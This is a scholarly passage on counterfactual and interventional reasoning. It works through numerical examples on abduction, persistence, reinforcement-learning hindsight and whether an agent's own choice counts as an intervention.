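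Bounds are the safest reply to the objection because they need no cross-world assumption. Balke and Pearl compute them by searching all the type probabilities that fit the data for the highest and lowest answers. In larger models the search can stop at a value that is highest or lowest only among nearby values, which makes the bounds wrong.

Analysts who want a narrower answer can add an assumption and say so. Balke and Pearl suggest that we might believe Bob never acts out of spite. This sets the probability of "does the opposite" to zero, which leaves 8/9 as the only possible answer. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which deals with choosing experiments to narrow such bounds, strictly separates assumptions from measurements. For a study of physical activity and diabetes, it lists five quantities that researchers could measure in a trial and a sixth,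 marked as an assumption, about what would happen to the same person both with and without physical activity. The price assigned to the sixth represents the commitment researchers would be making, not the expense of a trial.

For outcomes on a numerical scale, the missing information is the correlation between the same person's outcomes with and without treatment. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that the average effect does not depend on this correlation, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The spread of the individual effects does depend on it. Suppose a treatment raises the average score by 5 points, and scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If the two outcomes are perfectly correlated, everybody gains 5 points. If they are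 perfectly negatively correlated, the treatment makes about 40 per cent of people worse off. Experimental data would look the same in both cases. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions about a person whose actual outcome we know, and concludes, like Balke and Pearl, that we must either specify the dependence or accept bounds.

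A more radical objection is that Bob may have no response type to specify, since having one requires a fact about what he would have done in either case. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces this objection to the statistician Philip Dawid, who holds that causal inference can do without counterfactuals. Pearl assumes that unmeasured details of Bob and his circumstances always determine what he would have done. Dawid sees no reason to believe in such determinism, and considers counterfactuals meaningless where it fails.

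Beckers agrees with Dawid about determinism and gives an argument that holds even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level. Suppose a cause has at least three possible states at that level, and each state fixes the outcome. A coarser variable records only whether the cause is in one particular state. In that state the outcome is certain, but otherwise it is a matter of chance. Removing the chance would require a background variable for the missing detail. Beckers requires every combination of background values to be possible, so the new variable would have to vary even when the cause is in that one state. But a state at the most detailed level has no further detail that could vary.

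The argument depends heavily on the requirement that all combinations be possible. Pearl could reply that we should have used the detailed variable from the start. Beckers anticipates this reply and answers that nobody has a criterion for good variable choice that doesn't beg the question.

Unlike Dawid, Beckers keeps counterfactuals. If a model includes every relevant cause, nothing outside it can connect what Bob did without Ann to what he would have done with her, so Beckers treats the two responses as independent. This gives the middle column of the table and a single answer of 0.9. But that answer depends on the model being complete. If illness is why Bob misses Ann's parties, and we add it to the model, the same method gives 8/9. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish in practice, except for systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

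Other recent work tries to use fewer cross-world assumptions. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, object that twin networks assume very many independences between the two worlds, and that the number grows doubly exponentially. Their alternative, for a programming language that combines logic with probability, builds on a single-world graph. It splits the changed variable into one part that records what actually happened and another that has the new value and passes it on to the variable's effects. In their tests this cut computing time by about 35 per cent compared with twin networks. A single-world graph of the party would contain Ann's actual absence and Bob's response to her presence, but not Bob's actual absence, which is what makes the question about tonight hard.

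Better experiments can also help, up to a point. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), following Raghavan and Bareinboim, sets out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter could physically sample. Some can be sampled if the experimenter can manipulate the channel that carries information from one variable to another. Suppose Bob decides whether to come by looking at the guest list. On an evening when Ann is staying home, the host could put her name on the list anyway and see what Bob does. Over many such evenings, the host would learn how Bob would respond to Ann's presence on evenings when she is in fact absent. But Bob sees only one list each evening, so the host still wouldn't learn how he would have responded on the same evening to the list with her name and the list without it.

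Suppose, finally, that the party is still going on. The host notices that Ann and Bob are both missing, and could phone Ann and ask her to come. Whether Bob will come if Ann agrees is a question about the future, but his absence so far may still be evidence of what he will do.

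## Acting on present evidence: when an action question needs abduction

The host wants to phone Ann because she and Bob are both missing, and if the call works, neither will be missing for much longer. In many decisions, an agent acts because of a fact it hopes to change. People take aspirin because they have a headache, and call a plumber because the sink leaks. The agent can't assume that this fact will stay the same, but the fact is also its best evidence about what is wrong.

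Pearl concludes from cases like these that "abduction-free action sentences are a fiction". Someone who acts because of an observation first has to infer what caused it, so in Pearl's view most questions about actions mean the same as counterfactual questions. If that is right, anyone deciding what to do should nearly always reason by abduction, action and prediction.

Pearl's example is a circuit whose output is too low. A technician could ask whether the output will rise if she replaces the transistor, or whether it would be higher had someone already replaced it. Pearl treats the two questions as equivalent, because she has to account for the low output to answer either one.

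Suppose the output is low exactly when the transistor or the wiring is faulty. The transistor is faulty with probability 0.05 and the wiring, independently, with probability 0.02, so the output is low with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. If the technician ignores the low output, she will expect a new transistor to give a normal output with probability 0.98, the probability that the wiring is sound. If she treats the low output as a fact about the circuit after the repair, that probability is 0, and no repair could work. Abduction gives the useful answer by treating the low output as evidence about which parts were faulty before the repair. A new transistor fixes the circuit only if the old one was faulty and the wiring is sound, which has probability 0.05 × 0.98 / 0.069 = 0.71 given the low output.

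In simple cases this kind of abduction is just diagnosis. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), a conference paper from 1996, develops a method for choosing repairs. The method uses the result that, when a device has exactly one faulty part and some conditions on how faults combine are met, the probability that replacing a part will fix the device equals the probability that this part caused the failure. For the transistor, diagnosis alone gives 0.72, which is slightly too high because both parts might be faulty.

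The technician can then use the diagnosis to choose which repair to try first. Breese and Heckerman show that trying repairs in decreasing order of their probability of success divided by their cost minimizes the average total cost. Suppose exactly one part is faulty, so the probabilities are 0.72 for the transistor and 0.28 for the wiring, and the repairs cost 30 and 10. The average cost is 30 + 0.28 × 10 = 32.8 if the technician starts with the transistor and 10 + 0.72 × 30 = 31.6 if they start with the wiring. The technician should therefore start with the wiring, although it is the less likely fault.

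### The switch that was already up

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, a 1993 conference paper, Pearl (2013) gives an example in which one more observation reverses what an agent should do. A robot complains that it is too dark, and a second robot tells it to push the light switch up. The first robot replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down.

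The advice makes sense because some switches work in reverse. Suppose that nine switches in ten are normal and that any switch is as likely to be up as down. There are then four possibilities:

| Type | Position | Light | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up | On | 0.45 |
| Normal | Down | Off | 0.45 |
| Reversed | Up | Off | 0.05 |
| Reversed | Down | On | 0.05 |

The darkness rules out the first and last rows. Of the two that remain, the one with a normal switch in the down position has probability 0.9, so pushing the switch up will turn on the light with probability 0.9. If we then learn that the switch is already up, only the third row remains. The switch must be reversed, so pushing it down is certain to turn on the light.

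Both observations are about things that the push will change. After the push, the switch's old position matters only because, together with the darkness, it showed how the switch works. A robot that ignored the observations would still expect a downward push to bring light with a probability of only 0.1. But a robot would contradict itself if it treated "the switch is up" as still true after the push. Pearl makes the same complaint about rules such as "if the light is on, turn it off", which give absurd results if a single variable represents the light's state both before and after the act.

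Pearl's own analysis uses degrees of surprise in place of probabilities, with degree 0 for a normal switch and degree 1 for a reversed one. It also states an assumption that the calculation above left unstated, that a property keeps its old value unless something causes it to change. To represent this, Pearl draws the causal graph twice, once for before the push and once for after it, and links each variable in the first graph to the same variable in the second. A change without a cause adds to the surprise. The switch moves because the robot pushes it, and the light responds to the switch, but nothing in the story would rewire the switch. Without this assumption, the second robot could have reasoned that most switches are normal, so this one would probably be normal again by the time anyone pushed it.

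### Coffee and tea

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, a conference paper from 1995, work through a larger example in which a government considers fixing the price of coffee. Let P be the price, Q the household demand for coffee, and T the demand for tea, which people buy instead when coffee is expensive:

```
P = 0.5 × Q + e1      e1 has mean 0 and variance 1
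Q = −1.8 × P + e2     e2 has mean 19 and variance 3
T = P + e3            e3 has mean 3 and variance 2
```

The background variables e1, e2 and e3 are independent and follow normal distributions. The most important is e2, which covers everything apart from the price that affects how much coffee people want, such as their income. Unlike the earlier models, this one has a loop, because price affects demand and demand affects price. The usual procedures still work, because the equations have exactly one solution for any values of the background variables. Putting the second equation into the first gives

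P = (e1 + 0.5 × e2) / 1.9

On average, the price is 5, the demand for coffee is 10 and the demand for tea is 8. What demand for coffee should we expect at a price of 7?

If the government sets the price to 7, it replaces the first equation with P = 7. This doesn't affect e2, so the expected demand is 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.40.

If we only observe a price of 7, we learn about e2, because strong demand is one cause of a high price. With normal distributions, learning that one variable is d units above its mean shifts the expected value of another by d times their covariance divided by the variance of the first. The variance of P is (1 + 0.25 × 3) / 1.9² = 0.485, and the covariance of e2 and P is 0.5 × 3 / 1.9 = 0.789, so each extra unit of observed price raises the expected value of e2 by about 1.63. A price of 7 is two units above average, so the expected value of e2 is 22.26 and the expected demand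 for coffee is 22.26 − 12.6 = 9.66.

Now suppose the demand for tea is 4, well below its average, and the government learns this before it sets the price. Weak demand for tea suggests that coffee is cheap, and cheap coffee suggests that e2 is low. The variance of T is 0.485 + 2 = 2.485, and its covariance with e2 is again 0.789. The expected value of e2 falls by 4 × 0.789 / 2.485 = 1.27, to 17.73, so the expected demand at a price of 7 is 17.73 − 12.6 = 5.13.

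If nobody intervenes, the tea figure barely changes the forecast. Expected demand for coffee is 10.13, slightly above average, because the low price offsets the low e2. Setting the price to 7 removes the low price but leaves e2 low. A government that has seen the tea figure should therefore expect demand to fall by 5 units, while one that has not should expect a fall of 3.6 units.

If the demand for tea reaches 4 only after the government has set the price, it is no longer evidence about the demand for coffee. The government knows why the price is 7, so the weak demand for tea must come from e3, which does not affect the demand for coffee. The expected demand for coffee is 6.40 again. In the table, E stands for expected value.

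| What happens | Expression | Expected demand for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes a price of 7 | E(Q given P = 7) | 9.66 |
| The government sets the price to 7 | E(Q given do(P = 7)) | 6.40 |
| Tea demand is 4, then the government sets the price to 7 | E(Q_{P=7} given T = 4) | 5.13 |
| The government sets the price to 7, then tea demand is 4 | E(Q given do(P = 7), T = 4) | 6.40 |

### Putting dates on the facts

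The last two rows seem to support Pearl. Both combine the same price with the same tea figure, but the counterfactual expression gives 5.13 and the action expression gives 6.40. A government that has just read the tea figure needs the counterfactual expression.

But the tea figure is the demand before the government acted in one row and the demand afterwards in the other. The model has only one variable for both, so the notation has to show which is meant. Suppose we date the variables, with P0, Q0 and T0 for today and P1, Q1 and T1 for tomorrow, when the price control begins. Tomorrow's price can't influence today's demand for tea, so T0 is an unaffected fact, as is everything else the government can observe before it acts.

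The rule for unaffected facts therefore applies, and the two expressions agree. To prove the rule, let a be the act, Y the outcome and z the evidence available at the time of choice, with P(z) above 0. Then

```
P(y | do(a), z) = P(Y_a = y and Z_a = z) / P(Z_a = z)
                = P(Y_a = y and Z = z) / P(Z = z)
                = P(Y_a = y | z)
```

The first and last steps follow from the definitions of the two expressions. The middle step can replace Z_a with Z because the act cannot change Z.

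An agent who chooses on present evidence can therefore use either expression, as long as the variables have dates. The two expressions differ only over facts that come too late to guide the act, such as tomorrow's demand for tea. Those facts may still guide the next act if the government can revise the price.

Pearl is right that the technician, the robot and the government all have to infer hidden causes from what they have seen. But with dated variables, this inference is ordinary conditioning on earlier facts, like a doctor's inference from a test result, and doesn't require comparing the actual world with an alternative one. Breese and Heckerman likewise distinguish "causal persistence", which links two real states of the world at different times, from the link between the actual state and a counterfactual one. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* discusses the counterfactual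 link.

### What lasts until the act

The proof shows that the two expressions are equal, but it doesn't give their value. Today's demand for tea is evidence about e2 today, but tomorrow's demand for coffee depends on e2 tomorrow. To predict one from the other, the government needs a persistence assumption about which background causes will keep their values until it acts.

Balke and Pearl mention this condition themselves. They say that their counterfactual answer can guide a decision about imposing price controls now if the disturbance to coffee demand "changes slowly", or at least infrequently.

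We can work out what happens when only part of it lasts. Suppose that e2 is the sum of its mean, a lasting part, and a one-off part that takes a new, independent value each day, and that the lasting part accounts for a share r of the variance. The tea figure lowers the expected value of today's e2 by 1.27, and the lasting part accounts for the same share r of this reduction. Tomorrow's one-off part has an expected value of 0, whatever happened today. The expected demand tomorrow is therefore

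E(Q1 given do(P1 = 7), T0 = 4) = 19 − 1.27r − 12.6 = 6.40 − 1.27r

If everything lasts, this is 5.13. If half the variance lasts, it is about 5.76. If nothing lasts, it is 6.40, the same as if nobody had looked at the demand for tea. The counterfactual answer, which is the demand there would have been today if the government had set today's price to 7, is 5.13 for any value of r.

The value of r can also affect which price is best. A seller who wants as much revenue as possible should maximise P × (e2 − 1.8 × P), so the best price is the expected value of e2 divided by 3.6. Given the tea figure, that price is 5.28 if nothing lasts and 4.92 if everything does. A wrong assumption in this case loses only about half a per cent of revenue, but a robot that wrongly assumes the light switch is no longer reversed will fail to turn the light on.

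Effects can last, just as background causes can. The ground stays wet for a while after someone turns off the sprinkler, although the undated garden model makes it dry as soon as no source of water is left. In the firing squad example, suppose that rifleman A shot without a signal and rifleman B did not shoot. The prisoner would be alive if A had held fire, but making A hold fire now will not bring him back. The counterfactual question and the action question would have opposite answers even if every background cause stayed the same. A dated model can represent this by making the prisoner's earlier state a cause of his later state, much as Pearl links each variable in the switch example to its later value. Pearl's equivalence therefore holds only where the act can still undo the effects that the observed fact has already had.

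In other cases, the way one variable responds to another stays the same after the act. Breese and Heckerman describe a computer user who sees that the printer icon is grey and wants to know whether it will return to normal once the computer is connected to the network. The icon may work properly, be stuck on grey, be stuck on normal, or work backwards. These are the same four response types that Bob had at the party. They use one copy of the network of variables for the time before the act and another for the time after it, and give both copies the same response type. The graph looks like a twin network, but the second copy describes the same printer a few minutes later.

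This arrangement can also combine facts from before and after an act. Suppose a document fails to print over the network. A technician can switch the computer to a local printer and try again. If the document prints, she can rule out many possible faults in the computer, and if it doesn't, a fault in the computer becomes more likely. Since the faults stay the same when she changes the setting, she can restore the original setting and use what she has learnt to choose a repair.

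The host of the party is in a similar position. If Bob's response type lasts all evening, the probability that he will come once Ann does, given his absence so far, is between 8/9 and 1. If his circumstances change so quickly that his absence at eight o'clock is no evidence of what he will do at nine, the probability is 0.9.

The host can answer this question by experiment, unlike the question of what Bob would have done at eight. The host can phone Ann on many evenings when both are missing and count how often Bob then comes. If Bob came thirty times out of thirty, a probability of 8/9 would be hard to believe, since it would produce such a run only about 3 per cent of the time. The host doesn't need to know whether illness or spite explains Bob's absences. For a forward-looking choice, the assumption is about two moments in the actual world instead of two possible worlds, so people can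 test it.

### What-if and hindsight

The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) separate two kinds of counterfactual question. A football player who passed the ball might ask, "What if I had taken a shot?" This is a what-if question, and its evidence includes the situation and the action but not the result. The player might also ask, "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" This is a hindsight question, because its evidence also includes the result.

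Schulte and Poupart prove that what-if questions need no special machinery when a program learns online, that is, from its own actions. Let o be what the program observed before acting, a the action it took and a′ the alternative. If o includes every cause of the action, apart from random noise that affects nothing else, then

P(y | o, a, do(a′)) = P(y | o, do(a′)) = P(y | o, a′)

Once we know o, the choice of a over a′ depends only on the noise, so it carries no further information about what would happen under a′. The program can look up what happened when it took a′ in the same situation. This requires the program to observe the causes of its own actions, which not every agent can do.

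In Schulte and Poupart's example, a coach watching from the sidelines can see only where a player is. Players shoot exactly when they are healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores exactly when the shooter meets both conditions and the goalie is unfit. Half of all players are healthy and half of all goalies are fit. Among players close to the goal who shoot, half score. If the coach could make any player close to the goal shoot, a quarter would score. But a player who is close to the goal and doesn't shoot must be injured, so the probability that he would have scored is 0. The conditional, interventional and counterfactual probabilities of scoring therefore all differ for the coach.

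Hindsight questions don't reduce to conditional probabilities even for the player. Suppose a healthy player close to the net passes up a shot, and his team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalie is unfit, so the player would certainly have scored if he had shot. Before the goal, the probability that he would have scored was one half.

In this model, a goalie's fitness doesn't change, so the player can also infer from the goal that his next shot from the same position will succeed. If scoring had depended on a gust of wind that lasted a few seconds, he could have learned just as much from the goal about the chance he had passed up, but nothing about a chance later in the match.

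*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) measures the difference in simulated robots and vehicles. In one example, a boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it off course. A world model, a learned predictor of what actions will do, can only average over the possible currents. But once the boat has moved, its position shows how far the current pushed it. To estimate where another heading would have taken the boat, the method starts from its observed position and adds the difference between the world model's predictions for the two headings.

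The same method is exact in the coffee model because the disturbance e2 adds to the effect of the price. If today's price is 5 and demand is 8, then at a price of 7 demand would have been 8 − 1.8 × 2 = 4.4. When a disturbance multiplies the effect of an action, as in a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of its normal power, the method can do worse than ignoring the outcome. In one such test it explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the ordinary predictor explained about 41 per cent.

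Where disturbances did add to the effects of actions, seeing the outcome helped a lot. After a single move, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. With the new method, it succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the task. A planner that knew the simulator's exact rules but had not seen the outcome succeeded in only 14 to 23 per cent.

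The benefit for later moves depended on whether the disturbance lasted. Over three moves with the same disturbance throughout, the method raised success rates from between 4 and 25 per cent to between 11 and 51 per cent. When each move had a new, independent disturbance, the change ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 6. With no disturbance at all, the method lowered success by 4 to 15 points because it corrected each new move for an unrelated error, so assuming too much persistence can be worse than ignoring the evidence.

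In another test, on a simulated robot hand, the disturbance had a lasting part and a part that, like e2 in the coffee model, changed with every move. As the changing part rose from a quarter of the variance to all of it, the accuracy of predictions made before the outcome fell from 72 to 38 per cent, while that of hindsight predictions fell only from 91 to 86 per cent. Hindsight predictions are about an alternative to a move already made, which shares all of that move's hidden causes, including one-off chance, whereas the next move shares only the lasting ones.

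## Whether an agent's own choice counts as an intervention

All the calculations so far have removed the equation for the act. This is easy to justify when someone outside the system acts on it, such as the person who jams rifleman A's rifle. But an agent's own choice usually has causes inside the model. Suppose Cheryl is deciding whether to eat a banana, and she is more likely to eat one when she has a potassium deficiency. If she evaluates her options with do(eat), she ignores the deficiency's influence on her choice, and she needs a reason for doing so.

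### Acts and actions

In Chapter 4 of *Causality* (2009), Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, as a response to the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings. An action is an option that the agent is still considering. Adam performs an act when he eats the apple because Eve handed it to him, but he is considering an action when he wonders what God would do if he ate it. Observers can predict acts and treat them as evidence of their causes. In Pearl's view, nobody can do either with an action until the agent carries it out and it becomes an act.

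Suppose a gardener turns on the sprinkler only on dry days. A neighbour who hears the sprinkler can infer that the day is dry. But it would be absurd for the gardener, when deciding whether to turn it on, to count a better chance of dry weather as a benefit.

Spelled out, the argument for using do(a) has two premises and a conclusion:

1. While an agent deliberates, it treats each of its options as open.
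2. An agent does not use the causes of its choice to infer whether it will take an open option, or use the option to infer those causes.
3. The agent should therefore model its choice as do(a), which removes the link between the act and its causes.

The word "open" can mean two things. It may mean only that the agent has not yet settled what to do. For example, a chess program compares moves it will reject, although its code and the position already determine its move. Every deliberating agent has open options in this sense, but we cannot infer anything from this about the arrows in the model. "Open" may also mean that no earlier cause influences the choice. That would justify removing the arrows into the choice, but the fact that an agent deliberates does not show that its choice is open in this sense.

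Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, considers an agent whose choice is fully determined by causes in the model. An intervention would require another cause of the act, independent of these, and there isn't one. Yet robots have to make decisions, and almost nobody thinks they have undetermined free will. Adding randomness to the agent doesn't solve the problem. If electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes move its arm, they count as interventions in the technical sense, but the agent doesn't control them.

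### Predicting one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended a strong version of the second premise. They held that someone who is deciding whether to do something cannot assign a probability to doing it.

One of their arguments is about betting. On a common view, believing something with probability 0.5 means being willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. Suppose going to the cinema instead of staying at home is worth $3 to a woman. A friend offers her a ticket that costs $5 and pays $10 if she stays at home. She can buy it, stay in and end up $2 better off. If the ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1, the odds are the same, but she does better to refuse it and see the film. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the prize as well as the odds, so it doesn't measure a probability.

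Levi also argued that agents who are certain they will choose rationally, and who know which option is best, must regard the other options as impossible for them, so they would have nothing to decide.

Włodek Rabinowicz (*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, 2002) and Alan Hájek (*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, 2016) reject the thesis. The betting example shows that a bet can change what someone does, so the bet is a poor measure of what she expected beforehand, but she may still have expected something. People reading a menu are often fairly sure what they will order, and this doesn't stop them from choosing. On James Joyce's intermediate view, free agents can have beliefs about what they will do, but need not base them on evidence such as their past behaviour, because their decision can make the belief true.

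If Spohn and Levi were right, their thesis would put pressure on anyone who treats a choice as evidence. Cheryl's probability of a deficiency is 0.2. If she treats eating a banana as evidence, this becomes 0.692 if she eats one and 0.027 if she doesn't. Together, these figures determine the probability p that she will eat it:

```
0.2 = 0.692 × p + 0.027 × (1 − p)
p   = 0.26
```

If Cheryl can't have a probability for eating the banana, she can't hold all three of the other figures. She could keep the 0.2 and stop treating her choice as evidence, as do(eat) requires, or she could give up having a definite probability for the deficiency. The thesis doesn't determine which she should do. It is also hard to see why she can't assign a probability of 0.26 to eating the banana, since she could get that figure by counting how often she has eaten one in the past.

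### One rule and two descriptions of a choice

Meek and Glymour (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. Two agents can both maximise expected utility using ordinary conditional probabilities and still choose differently, if one conditions on the act and the other on an intervention to bring it about. They would then agree on what makes a choice rational but disagree about how choices come about. Meek and Glymour apply this to cases like Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the choice.

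We can represent this by adding a variable I to Cheryl's model. I is a cause of eating and has no causes of its own in the model. When I is idle, eating depends on the deficiency as usual. When I has the value "eat" or "abstain", it settles the matter. Since I is independent of the deficiency, conditioning on I = eat leaves the probability of a deficiency at 0.2, and so

P(migraine | I = eat) = P(migraine | do(eat)) = 0.26

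The rule favours the banana by 1 unit of utility if Cheryl thinks she is intervening, but favours going without it by about 9.6 units if she thinks the usual causes produce her choice.

Cheryl may not know which description is true. Suppose she is equally confident that she is intervening whichever option she takes, and uses that confidence to weight the two figures. She should then eat the banana only if her confidence is above 91 per cent.

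In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a reply that avoids this calculation. Someone could hold that only interventions are genuine choices and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, Cheryl should eat the banana and ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, even if she thinks it very likely. This protects the rule, but the advice is for a situation she may think she is hardly ever in.

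### Where conditioning on an intervention goes wrong

Even if every choice is an intervention, conditioning on it can fail to give the answer that causal decision theorists want, for instance when the agent has evidence about an effect of the choice. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Meek and Glymour's proposal to such cases, including decisions by people with crystal balls.

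The proposal handles well a case in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a smoker that their lungs will blacken whatever happens. Once the smoker takes this into account, intervening to smoke is no further evidence of cancer, so they may as well smoke if they enjoy it.

Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives an example that the proposal handles badly, and credits it to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random, break down the door if necessary, and steal what he can. A householder's crystal ball shows their own door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. They could kick it down themselves, at the cost of a sore foot. The relevant probabilities are:

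```
P(burgled | do(kick), door down)       = 0.001
P(burgled | do(don't kick), door down) = 1
```

If the householder kicks the door down, their kick explains the picture in the crystal ball; otherwise, only the burglar can explain it. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives them a strong reason to kick the door down, although the kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks.

Stern proposes treating the news about the door as an intervention too. This cuts the door's links to the kick and to the burglar, so the probability of a burglary is 0.001 whatever the householder does. The counterfactual procedure also removes the reason to kick, but it keeps the news as evidence. Kicking the door doesn't affect whether there is a burglary, so P(burgled_kick | door down) equals P(burgled | door down), and the probability is the same without the kick. The kick does affect the state of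 tomorrow's door. An agent usually learns such facts too late to use them in a choice, but the householder learns this one in time from the crystal ball, so here the difference between the action question and the counterfactual question changes what the householder should do.

A second difficulty arises even without a crystal ball. Schwarz, developing an observation of Stern's, imagines an agent who is equally confident in two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance that the agent will intervene to smoke is 0.9, and so is the chance of cancer. Under the second, both chances are 0.1. Under both hypotheses, smoking and cancer have no influence on each other. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 if the agent abstains. Smoking therefore looks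 dangerous, even though the agent is certain that it has no effect on cancer.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern suggests removing the correlation by requiring that the chances just before a genuine choice favour no option over another. Both hypotheses would then give smoking the same chance, so smoking would be no evidence for either. Stern is attracted to the idea because of the problems it solves, but does not claim to have shown that it is true. The restriction seems too strict for ordinary people, whose upbringing, genes and personality incline them towards some choices before they start to deliberate.

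In an earlier proposal of Stern's, as Schwarz explains it, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option under each causal hypothesis, then averages the results using the probabilities the hypotheses had before the choice. The probability of cancer is then 0.5 for both options, so one no longer falsely appears more dangerous than the other.

Schwarz points out that with this method we no longer need interventions at all. For Cheryl, we can treat "deficiency" and "no deficiency" as two dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the outcomes depend on her options:

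```
Eat:       0.2 × (1 − 18) + 0.8 × (1 − 2) = −4.2
Don't eat: 0.2 × (0 − 18) + 0.8 × (0 − 2) = −5.2
```

The 18 and the 2 are the expected costs of a migraine with and without the deficiency. The results are the same as with do(eat), but we haven't assumed anything about how Cheryl's choice comes about. We have only kept the probability of a deficiency at 0.2 while comparing her options. An evidential decision theorist would object to this, because they think she should use 0.69 when she evaluates eating the banana. Calling the choice an intervention therefore doesn't settle the disagreement about which probabilities should guide it.

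Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, likewise holds that causal effects should guide choices although actions are not generally interventions. His example is parents choosing a school. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose an expensive one, and household wealth also improves exam results in other ways. Suppose half of all households are wealthy, and 80 per cent of these choose an expensive school, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The pass rates are:

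| Household | Expensive school | Cheaper school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 80% | 70% |
| Not wealthy | 50% | 40% |
| All who choose this school | 74% | 46% |

Wealthy and less wealthy children each gain only 10 points from an expensive school, although the bottom row makes the gain look like 28. Papineau thinks the 10 points should matter to a parent, and that "intervention" is just a technical way of describing a comparison in which the other causes of the result stay fixed.

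### Choices that respond to what the agent knows

Parents can make this comparison without assuming that their choice has no causes. They know how wealthy they are, so they can compare the entries in their own row of the table. Their choice depends on their wealth, but once they have accounted for their wealth, the choice is no further evidence about their child's prospects.

This also works for agents that respond to complicated information. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has recorded before it chooses. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of each act for each history. Adopting a policy replaces the old equation for the act with a new one, where do(a) would replace it with a constant. *Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, distinguishes "hard" interventions from "soft" ones, and a policy is soft because the act still depends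 on other variables. For a single decision, its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_y P(y | h, do(a)) × utility(y)

The gardener's rule of watering only on dry days is a policy. We can calculate its effects even though it makes watering correlate with dry weather.

To use the formula, the agent needs P(y | h, do(a)), but its records may only show P(y | h, a), which is how often y followed when some agent with history h did a. Let w stand for any hidden causes of the outcome. Then

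```
P(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_w P(y | h, a, w) × P(w | h)
P(y | h, a)     = Σ_w P(y | h, a, w) × P(w | h, a)
```

The two are equal if P(w | h, a) = P(w | h), which means the choice gives no evidence about the hidden causes once we know the history. This holds if the act and the outcome have no hidden common cause given h. Schulte and Poupart's result about what-if questions depends on the same condition.

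*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves the equality for robots that handle objects. The paper stresses that hidden causes of the outcome don't break the equality as long as they don't also influence the choice in a way that the history leaves out. For example, a robot may not know how heavy a block is. Suppose that, given the robot's recorded history, the block is heavy with probability 0.3, and that a hard push succeeds with probability 0.8 if the block is heavy and 0.4 if it is light. If the robot's program chooses using only that history, a hard push succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, whether we condition on the push or intervene.

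Now suppose the records come from a human operator who could feel the block's weight, which nobody wrote down. The operator pushed hard 90 per cent of the time when the block was heavy and 10 per cent when it was light. The block was therefore heavy in 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent, of the recorded hard pushes, and 72 per cent of all the recorded hard pushes succeeded. A robot that learnt from the records would expect its hard pushes to succeed 72 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent would.

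The records must also contain examples of the alternative acts. Yang and colleagues note that if a policy always chooses the same act after a given history, its records contain no evidence about what the other acts would have led to.

This condition explains Pearl's contrast between acts and actions in more ordinary terms. The neighbour hasn't looked outside, so they can learn something about the weather from the sprinkler, but the gardener can't because they had already seen the weather their decision was based on. An agent that knows everything its choice depends on, apart from irrelevant noise, learns nothing more about the hidden causes by making it, even if the choice is completely determined. Cheryl's case differs because the deficiency influences her choice and she can't tell whether she has it.

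### Deciding which acts are interventions

Cheryl could insist that her choice is genuine only if the deficiency has no influence on it. Every genuine choice would then be an intervention by definition, but this would not tell her whether this morning's choice is genuine. Jørgensen and colleagues identify the same circularity in experiments. In their dialogue, Sofia accepts Omar's attempt to intervene only after it gives the result she predicted.

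The figures in the dialogue show how little Sofia has established. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that A will still average 0 if Omar sets B to 5. If B causes A instead, A will average 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, by the same calculation as in the coffee example.

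Someone who believed that B causes A could do what Sofia did, rejecting every attempt until the average of A was 2.5. Each would see every attempt they accepted as confirming their own theory.

A better rule for deciding which acts count is hard to find. Jørgensen and colleagues list four conditions that seem reasonable. An act that has exactly the results of an intervention in the model should count as that intervention. No act should count as two interventions with different predicted results. Whether an act counts should not depend on which other interventions we are considering, and an act that creates new dependencies between the variables should not count. They prove that no rule except the circular one meets all four.

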